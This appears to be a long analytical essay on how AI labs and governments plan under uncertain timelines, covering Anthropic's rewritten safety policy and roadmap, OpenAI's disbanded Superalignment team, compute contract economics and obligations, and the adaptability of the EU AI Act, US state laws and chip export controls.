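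The critics have the stronger argument. In 2023, Anthropic presented the pause as a commitment and specifically rejected other companies' models as an excuse for not pausing. People joined the company, or stopped criticising it, partly because of this. The defence is stronger for ASL-3, where Anthropic did roughly what it had said it would.

Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, but changed their minds. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option. They value the risk reports, especially because these cover internal models. The loss of the pause troubled them less than it did others because they had never thought a pause was likely.

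Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. Dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and a candid report about those risks won't cause as much alarm as a pause would. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies since 2023, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest some promises it could easily have made, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

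Anthropic arguably had a fourth option, to promise a pause of fixed length, perhaps a month or two, while outsiders examined the model. That would not have been long enough to build security that could keep out a state. But the company's six-week delay in November suggests it could have kept such a promise, which would have made the promise easier to believe.

### Eight months of the roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a test of Karnofsky's theory that modest goals get more done. It began in February 2026 with eight goals, and Anthropic added another in April. The table shows what had happened to these nine goals by October 19, based on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and its archive of previous goals.

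| Goal | Target date | Outcome | Stated reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 | |
| First phase of one of those projects, a prototype of work under extreme security (added in April) | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved" | More basic security work would do more good in the meantime |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29, with no dated successor | Other internal processes would create enough pressure |
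| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete July 8 | |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution, the public statement of how the model should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired | Anthropic wanted to reconsider which alignment goals work best |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 | |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open | |
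| Record and monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open | |
| Improve security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open, and extended to data centres and computing platforms | Anthropic was building more of its own data centres |

Anthropic completed four of its eight original goals, retired one and was still working on three. That is a decent record, though two of the completed goals were only to start some projects and write a report. The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success, because Anthropic had said in February how it would judge the result and was only moderately confident of succeeding.

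"Broadly achieved" is harder to assess. The security prototype was supposed to include physical protection to match its isolated networks, but Anthropic put most of its effort into measuring how much the isolation would slow its researchers. The postponement shows how hard it is to hold a company to goals like these. Anthropic says it tries not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it, but may change a goal when its priorities change. An outsider can't easily tell which has happened. Here it may have been some of both, since the company had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible soon.

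Under its constitution goal, Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It did so, but stopped checking routinely because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less thoroughly than it had intended. Anthropic had good reasons to replace the goal but didn't. As a result, when it announced three weeks after the goal ended that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, alignment was the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal.

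The roadmap covers only a short period, and that period has shrunk. In February 2026 the furthest target was a little over 16 months away and the median was about nine months away. By October 19 Anthropic had added two policy goals, one on outside evaluators and one on the pace of AI development, both due within three months. The furthest target was then just over eight months away, and the median was less than two and a half months away.

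| | February 19, 2026 | October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open goals | 8 | 5 |
| Median time to target | 9 months | 2.4 months |
| Time to furthest target | 16 months | 8 months |

Anthropic thought AI might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. When it announced in November that it had met that threshold, none of its five open goals was due yet, and the largest security goal wasn't due until July.

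Near-term goals are easier to plan and to check. But if every goal has to be achievable within about a year, the plan will leave out measures that take three years, however important they are. Anthropic's prototype of work under extreme security partly addresses this problem, because its first phase was meant to estimate how much such a slow measure would cost and how long it would take. The roadmap still has no date by which the company's models would be safe from a foreign intelligence service.

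### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI made a much longer commitment. It formed a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale.

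OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Its work was spread across other teams. Leike said publicly that the group had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety.

Changing forecasts don't explain this well, because the plan's deadline still looks sensible. Its four years would have ended in July 2027, and Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year unless developers deliberately slow down. OpenAI didn't protect the staff and chips the team needed to meet the deadline.

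OpenAI has done better with its targets for automating research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI met the first target on time and has restated the second. "Intern" is a loose standard, so this target was easier to meet than the goal of solving alignment. The targets also had a commercial advantage, because an automated researcher helps OpenAI build better products, whereas the Superalignment team had to compete with those products for computing power. That team, which planned to use automated research for safety, no longer exists.

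### Google DeepMind's methods for short notice

In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that they were highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive but that it could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, one the company could put into practice quickly if it had to. This led them to concentrate on methods that fit into how developers already train and run models, such as better oversight during training and monitoring afterwards.

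DeepMind's approach gives it safety tools that it can use if advanced AI arrives early and keep improving if it arrives late. The approach is weaker if today's methods can't control much more capable systems, because a solution might then require a long research programme with nothing usable at short notice. DeepMind's researchers also assume that AI will improve without large sudden jumps as developers put more resources into it, which would let them test each method before they depend on it. Recent large jumps in performance on hacking tests give some reason to doubt that assumption.

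DeepMind's plan has held up better than Superalignment or Anthropic's commitment to pause, but it is also easier to keep. It is a research agenda with no deadline and no promise to stop, so DeepMind could fall well behind on it without visibly breaking a commitment.

### How much was due to timelines?

Anthropic's promise to pause was hard to keep because timelines were short and the company was unwilling to fall behind its competitors. If it had expected dangerous capabilities in 2040, it could have spent 14 years building security that could withstand state attackers while it continued to develop models. Even if it had expected them within two years, it could have paused without falling behind if every rival had faced the same legal requirements.

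Changes in the forecasts explain much less. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in early 2025, when many forecasters were moving their dates earlier. Most had moved them later again by the time the new policy took effect a year afterwards, but Anthropic didn't restore the promise. The possibility of arrival within two years made the old policy awkward, whatever the median forecast was.

Politics mattered because regulation could have removed the competitive problem. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Karnofsky regards the lack of sufficient regulation as nothing new and puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. Some of those flaws would have caused trouble on any timeline. Anthropic had tied the threat of a pause to security standards it had never clearly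 defined, and left its own staff to decide whether the threat applied.

Anthropic changed its roadmap for more ordinary reasons. It moved people to more urgent security work, found that one check was redundant and decided that another deadline wouldn't help. Timelines had more influence on the roadmap's original goals, because the company was preparing for a capability that might arrive in early 2027 and chose goals it could mostly reach by then. Superalignment's target date still looks reasonable, but the project failed because OpenAI gave other work priority.

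## How compute is bought before demand is known

A ten-year contract for computing power binds a lab more tightly than its own safety policy, which it can rewrite at any time. The lab can leave the contract only if the supplier agrees or fails to deliver. Labs sign such contracts because data centres are slow to build. In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic therefore had to choose its capacity for 2027 before it knew how 2026 would go.

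Money shortens the wait for compute only up to a point, because some requirements, such as permits and a large power connection, are hard to get quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread one project over five sites with several developers, each of which already had requirements like these in place.

### Capability comes before revenue

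Amodei's hunch was that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. Labs would earn revenue from it only as customers adopted it, which takes time. A drug designed by AI still has to be tested, approved and manufactured. Large companies adopt even Claude Code, Anthropic's easily installed programming tool, many months after start-ups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it. In the slowest case Amodei found plausible, this AI arrives in 2028 and the industry's revenue doesn't reach trillions of dollars until 2030.

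Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A lab that counted on this might reserve $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, and the lab would be $750 billion short in the first year. Growth of just under ninefold a year would bring revenue to $800 billion, which Amodei said would still bankrupt the lab.

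An error in the date is just as dangerous, because when revenue is growing tenfold a year, a lab that is one year behind schedule has a tenth of the revenue it expected. This is why Amodei said that a lab that buys compute for mid-2027 goes bankrupt if the AI arrives in mid-2028. Forecasters moved their dates by a year or more twice during 2026, so no existing forecast is precise enough to justify an order that would bankrupt the lab if the AI came a year late.

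Patel objected that a real country of geniuses wouldn't need to wait for customers. If banks and drug companies didn't hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of research compute brings less progress than the last, and that a lab could go bankrupt before the gains arrived. Patel thought buying compute cautiously made more sense for someone who expected powerful AI to take much longer.

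Amodei has the stronger argument in this exchange, because suppliers have to be paid every month and a company founded by an AI would still need time to earn revenue. A lab that expects powerful AI very soon might still order compute cautiously, so outsiders can't infer its timeline from how much it buys.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists use the example of a newspaper seller to study this kind of purchase. The seller loses sales by ordering too few copies and wastes money by ordering too many. The *newsvendor rule* finds the order with the highest average profit. In Amodei's simplified figures, $50 billion of compute supports $150 billion of sales, or $3 for each dollar. A lab pays for the last dollar of compute whether or not it is used, but earns $3 from it only if demand is high enough, so it is worth buying if the chance of using it is more than one in three. The lab should therefore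 buy enough compute to meet demand up to its 67th percentile, which leaves a one-in-three chance that demand will exceed capacity.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a much lower percentile, a slow-growth case near the 10th, so that it can still pay its suppliers if demand falls short, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

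The two percentiles are answers to different questions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lab thinks customers will want one of ten equally likely amounts of its services next year: $60, $90, $120, $150, $180, $210, $240, $300, $390 or $600 billion. Compute is its only cost.

| Compute bought | Sales it can serve | Average profit | Chance of a loss | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
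| $20 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | 0% | $40 billion profit |
| $60 billion | $180 billion | $90 billion | 0% | Break even |
| $80 billion | $240 billion | $97 billion | 10% | $20 billion loss |
| $100 billion | $300 billion | $95 billion | 20% | $40 billion loss |
| $200 billion | $600 billion | $34 billion | 50% | $140 billion loss |

Under the newsvendor model, the best order is $80 billion of compute. A lab that buys only what it could pay for in the worst case, when sales are $60 billion, orders $60 billion. That is still enough compute to serve $180 billion of sales, near the middle of the range, so planning on the 10th percentile is less cautious than it sounds.

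The smaller order gives up $7 billion of average profit to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20 billion. The newsvendor rule treats that loss like any other, but a lab that can't pay its bills may also lose everything it would have earned later. For a lab with no savings, the smaller order is better if the lab's future is worth more than $70 billion (7 ÷ 0.1). Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round in May that valued the company at $965 billion. A 10% chance of losing that much is an average loss of $96.5 billion, far more than the $7 billion gained from the larger order.

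With $20 billion in savings, the lab in the example would survive its worst year and could place the larger order. A well-funded lab can therefore buy closer to the newsvendor amount than a poorly funded one with the same forecast.

### What happens to spare chips

A lab can run experiments on compute it doesn't sell. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab uses half its compute for research and half to serve customers. If demand is higher than expected, the lab moves some of its research compute to customers and its profits rise. If demand is lower, it makes a loss, but its researchers get more compute.

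Using spare compute for research makes a larger order more attractive on average. Suppose each dollar of spare compute produces research worth 50 cents. An extra dollar of compute is worth buying if the chance of selling it is above 20%, since 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × $0.50 = $1. The order that is best on average therefore rises from the 67th percentile of demand to the 80th. But the research doesn't bring in cash when the bills arrive, so it does nothing to prevent bankruptcy, and the gap between the best order on average and the safe order widens.

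A lab that buys compute in advance and then sells less than it expected has more compute left for making its models stronger, at least until its money runs out. Falling demand for AI could therefore briefly speed up AI progress, while a government watching the sales figures might expect a slowdown.

### Minimum payments and exit clauses

In a *take-or-pay* contract, the buyer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives Anthropic's minimums with three cloud companies, taken from its filing to go public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes the much looser terms of its deal with SpaceX.

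| Supplier | Payment | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft breaches the contract, or hasn't delivered a block of capacity |
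| SpaceX, May 2026 deal | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion.

Suppliers want long leases because they, or their partners, borrow to build, and a long lease gives lenders some assurance that they will be repaid. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, guarantees much of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is also last in line for repayment, pays 8.5%. A lab that insisted on being able to leave at any time would have to pay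 more or find a supplier rich enough to take the risk itself.

Short contracts are also risky for the lab, because the supplier can leave too. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at one of the sites where Anthropic rents capacity, according to SpaceX's share filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). After further deals, the SpaceX capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May, before its replacements are ready. Cape Fear Advisors also counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

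Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and could put their own models first when chips are scarce. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic is trying to depend on them less through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years, at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. This gives Anthropic more control over its supply but locks it into the leases.

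### The shortage of 2026

Amodei had expected Anthropic's growth to slow somewhat in 2026, but annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic hadn't reserved enough compute for this. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than similar compute on long-term ones. From the second quarter to the third, its total bill for computing and infrastructure rose by 77% while its revenue rose by 47%, so its revenue per dollar of that bill fell from about $2.07 to about $1.72.

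Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, which is only a guess, the shortage added about $1.7 billion to the quarter's costs. Anthropic would also have lost revenue from any customers who went elsewhere because it couldn't serve them, but nobody has published a figure for that.

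This supports Amodei's claim that the two kinds of mistake are unequal. Anthropic bought too little compute in a year of extraordinary demand and still came close to breaking even. But this is only one case, and the company was lucky that others had compute to rent out. If all the labs had underestimated demand by as much, there might have been none available at any price.

### $900.9 billion of obligations

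Anthropic has since committed to far more compute. A statement on the website of GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Amodei roughly estimates that each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, so ten gigawatts would cost $100–150 billion a year.

In a filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes additional chips from Google for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125–150 billion.

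Half the obligations therefore fall after 2030, Kokotajlo's median estimate in early 2026 for when AI will match top experts. If he is right, Anthropic will pay most of them under conditions its planners can hardly predict. The compute might then be worth many times its price, or better methods might have made much of it unnecessary.

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it owes. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering them discounts for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is less than a sixth of what it owes over the 12 months from September.

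Savings cover the difference for now. On September 30, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. On November 20, it closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion.

If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, revenue would be about $68 billion a year. The table gives a rough estimate of when compute bills would use up the September savings if revenue stopped growing or halved. It leaves out salaries, other running costs, further borrowing and the money from the share sale.

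| Revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall after that | September savings run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $3 billion | $49 billion | Spring 2030 |
| Falls to $34 billion a year | $37 billion | $83 billion | Late 2028 |

Anthropic could probably survive a long stretch without growth, which makes Amodei's 10th-percentile claim believable. If its revenue halved, it would have about two years to renegotiate, and probably less after paying its staff. But the company says in its October filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash that its commitments require.

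Some of the financing also postpones payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, with the 9% interest added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Each $1 billion borrowed grows to about $1.5 billion after five years without repayment. This helps the lab if revenue arrives a year or two late, but makes a longer delay worse.

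### OpenAI's shrinking total

OpenAI committed to spend more than Anthropic, on less revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annualised revenue to be above $20 billion by the end of that year. The commitments were therefore up to 70 times annualised revenue. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is about 13 times its annualised revenue, though it made most of them after its revenue had jumped.

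In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower figure of roughly $600 billion for compute by 2030. Altman's earlier total averages $175 billion a year over eight years, and the new one averages about $120 billion a year over five. The two may cover different kinds of spending, so the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI cancelled anything. Altman's total was also a much looser statement than a list of obligations in a securities filing, which a company is legally responsible for.

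Headline totals like Altman's can mix binding contracts with options and plans. A lab can drop a plan when its forecast changes, but it still owes any take-or-pay minimum. Judging how committed a lab is requires knowing its minimum payments, their dates and the exit clauses, which few private companies publish. Amodei said in the same month that some other companies didn't seem to have "written down the spreadsheet". He didn't name them, and he had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look prudent.

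### Governments as buyers

Governments also buy compute, mainly for universities, start-ups and public research. They don't need to sell the capacity and are very unlikely to go bankrupt over it, so they can buy for a higher percentile of forecast demand than a lab can. The greater risk to a public programme is that a new government cancels it.

Britain's public computing plans have already survived one change of government. In August 2024 a newly elected government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had never set aside the money. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that the previous government had announced in 2023, became fully operational in July 2025. The government plans to expand its national pool of AI computers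 twentyfold by 2030. It can spread this expansion over several purchases, adjusting the size or type of each as chips and demand change.

In a larger European Union effort, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for four "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In April it raised the number to as many as five, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. The fund is still small compared with the labs' spending, since €20 billion is roughly what Anthropic owes for four months of the year to September 2027.

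Neither programme depends on transformative AI arriving by a particular date. If it comes late, researchers can still use the machines for ordinary science. If it comes early, the machines already running could give public testers some capacity that no lab controls, but sites still under construction would help little. Chips also age quickly, so a government that bought all its 2030 capacity today would have outdated machines by then. That is a good reason to secure sites and power connections early and order the chips late.

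### Pressure against slowing down

A lab that owes $70.7 billion in a year pays about $5.9 billion a month, whether or not it is making progress. This could make its leaders reluctant to pause, though how reluctant depends on what they would be pausing.

Slowing research costs a lab less than the size of its compute contracts implies, because the lab can rent the freed chips to customers. During the 2026 shortage, slowing research would even have saved Anthropic money, because the freed chips could have replaced some of its expensive short-term compute. Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap research at 15% of a lab's compute fits this incentive, as long as customers want the rest. Holding back a finished model costs more, because customers without long-term contracts can switch to a rival that has released a better one. Long compute contracts therefore give labs a much stronger incentive against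 delaying releases than against delaying research.

Other terms may add to the pressure. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding just when its income was weakest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but leave other decisions about pacing to industry-wide rules. He thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

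A month later, ten days after closing its share offering, Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay, which was more than that reading suggested it would do alone. The delay shows that $900.9 billion of obligations doesn't rule out every delay, but it is weak evidence about whether a long one is possible, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout.

New shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to go faster. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. The company must also balance profit against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. But these protections don't reduce the minimum payments it owes suppliers under its contracts.

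Labs could ask for terms that let them postpone payments if a regulator orders a pause. Microsoft's contract already has a similar condition, which releases Anthropic from capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Suppliers would charge for the extra risk, and their lenders might refuse to accept it. Without such a clause, a lab that had to pause could try to sublet its chips. That works if the other labs carry on, but if an agreement made every lab cut its compute use at once, there would be few customers for the chips.

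## How AI rules cope with a moving technology

A contract clause excusing labs from payment during a government-ordered pause would help only if a government had the legal power to order one. Legislators have to decide which models such a power covers and when it starts, often years before anyone uses it. The European Union began writing its AI rules in 2021, so it has had the longest to see how well such decisions last.

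### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can screen job applicants, write poems and debug software even if their developer intended none of those uses.

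OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating. The EU then "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A deal in December 2023 required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

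CFG points out that the Act took over three years to pass while AI development kept speeding up. One advantage of the slow process was that negotiators could add the new rules to an unfinished bill. If the Act had passed in 2022, they would have needed a second law.

### Where the dates stand

The Act came into force in August 2024, with its rules starting on different dates. The EU has since changed several of them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, and was the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table draws mainly on Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

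| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force |
| Enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | August 2, 2026 | In force |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, for new systems | August 2, 2026 | In force |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | In force since December 2, 2026 |
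| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | None | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| At least one supervised testing scheme in each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

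Cooley also lists an extension to August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, but the 2024 Act already set that date for systems in use before the rules began.

The high-risk rules for AI in hiring and policing were in the 2021 proposal and will now start more than six and a half years after it. The rules for general-purpose models came later but already apply, partly because outside experts drafted a voluntary code of practice in less than a year, which gave developers something to follow. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards that were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to this delay and to countries that were slow to set up their national authorities. The EU had to postpone the rules because it had underestimated how long these preparations would take, not because AI had made the rules obsolete.

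The Commission first proposed a more adaptive schedule. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and the rules for products after twelve. Without that confirmation, they would have started on the dates that are now law. Legislators kept only those final dates, which gave companies a date to plan around but removed any chance of starting early. For example, if the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the hiring rules could have started that July instead of in December.

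CFG had warned that the Act would be difficult to amend, yet the Omnibus took only about eight months from proposal to law. A postponement that most companies want is easier to agree on than a new burden, but the EU also used the Omnibus to add the ban on sexual images. The Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and legislators added this ban after "nudification" apps had spread widely.

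### A threshold that drifts in two directions

A limit on training operations is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model R1 was built on, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, was therefore at about a third of the EU threshold.

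This will happen more often as algorithms improve. CFG cites estimates from Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer can get the same ability from a third of the operations a year later. Developers have also been using four to five times as many operations for training each year. The table starts with the EU's threshold in June 2024 and applies both trends, using 4.5 for the yearly growth in training operations.

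| Date | Threshold that would cover the same level of ability | Threshold that would keep pace with the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| December 2026 | 6 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| December 2027 | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

By now, the EU should have lowered the threshold to about a sixteenth of its original level if it is worried about what a model can do, or raised it about fortyfold if it wants to regulate only the few leading developers. The exact figures are doubtful because they are based on long-run averages. If AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, a threshold based on capability should fall even faster. If algorithms improved at double the usual pace, it would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold.

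The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, which it writes itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power. If the Omnibus was the first set of amendments, the threshold hadn't changed before July 2026. Cooley lists the rules for general-purpose models among those the Omnibus left unchanged. The Act also doesn't clearly settle which way the threshold should move. It defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a better model exists.

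The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results and number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. Developers of models above the threshold can argue that their model doesn't pose a systemic risk. These provisions suit a changing technology better than the threshold does, because they let officials assess the model itself. They also help officials deal with the fact that a model may become much more capable when its user gives it more computing power to work on a problem, which no training threshold can measure.

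### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave more of the detail to companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
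|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers |
| Company must review its safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Company must report a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| State must review | Definitions of the models and developers covered, every year from January 1, 2027 | The work of a new oversight office, in an annual report |
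| Who can change the thresholds | The legislature | The legislature |

Both laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly leave its contents to the company. A company can therefore respond to a new danger within weeks, without waiting for legislators, but it can also weaken its framework. Under SB 53, it must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days, as Anthropic already did when it dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 would require a more secretive company to disclose a similar change, but wouldn't prevent it from making one.

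The thresholds themselves are much harder to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about a thirtieth of the compute set by the 10²⁶ threshold, is already a difficult case for the department to consider. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has some power to write detailed rules, so the state's reporting duties may be easier to adjust than California's.

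DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the three-year ban in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of a federal law could override three state laws on frontier developers. That would have stopped New York's law before anyone had seen how it worked in practice.

### Chip controls and the date they were built for

The United States has changed its export controls on AI chips far more often than the EU has changed its AI Act. The Commerce Department can usually rewrite the controls without a vote in Congress, and parts of the first rule took effect the day it was announced.

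| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of chips that exceed limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips, along with advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Drops the link-speed test, after Nvidia had sold China powerful chips with slower links |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools |
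| January–May 2025 | Announces worldwide limits that sort countries into three tiers, then abandons them days before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 rule |
| Summer 2025 | Agrees to allow H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Says it will allow sales of the more powerful H200, in return for 25% |
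| November 2026 | Tightens chip limits again shortly before the summit in Shenzhen |

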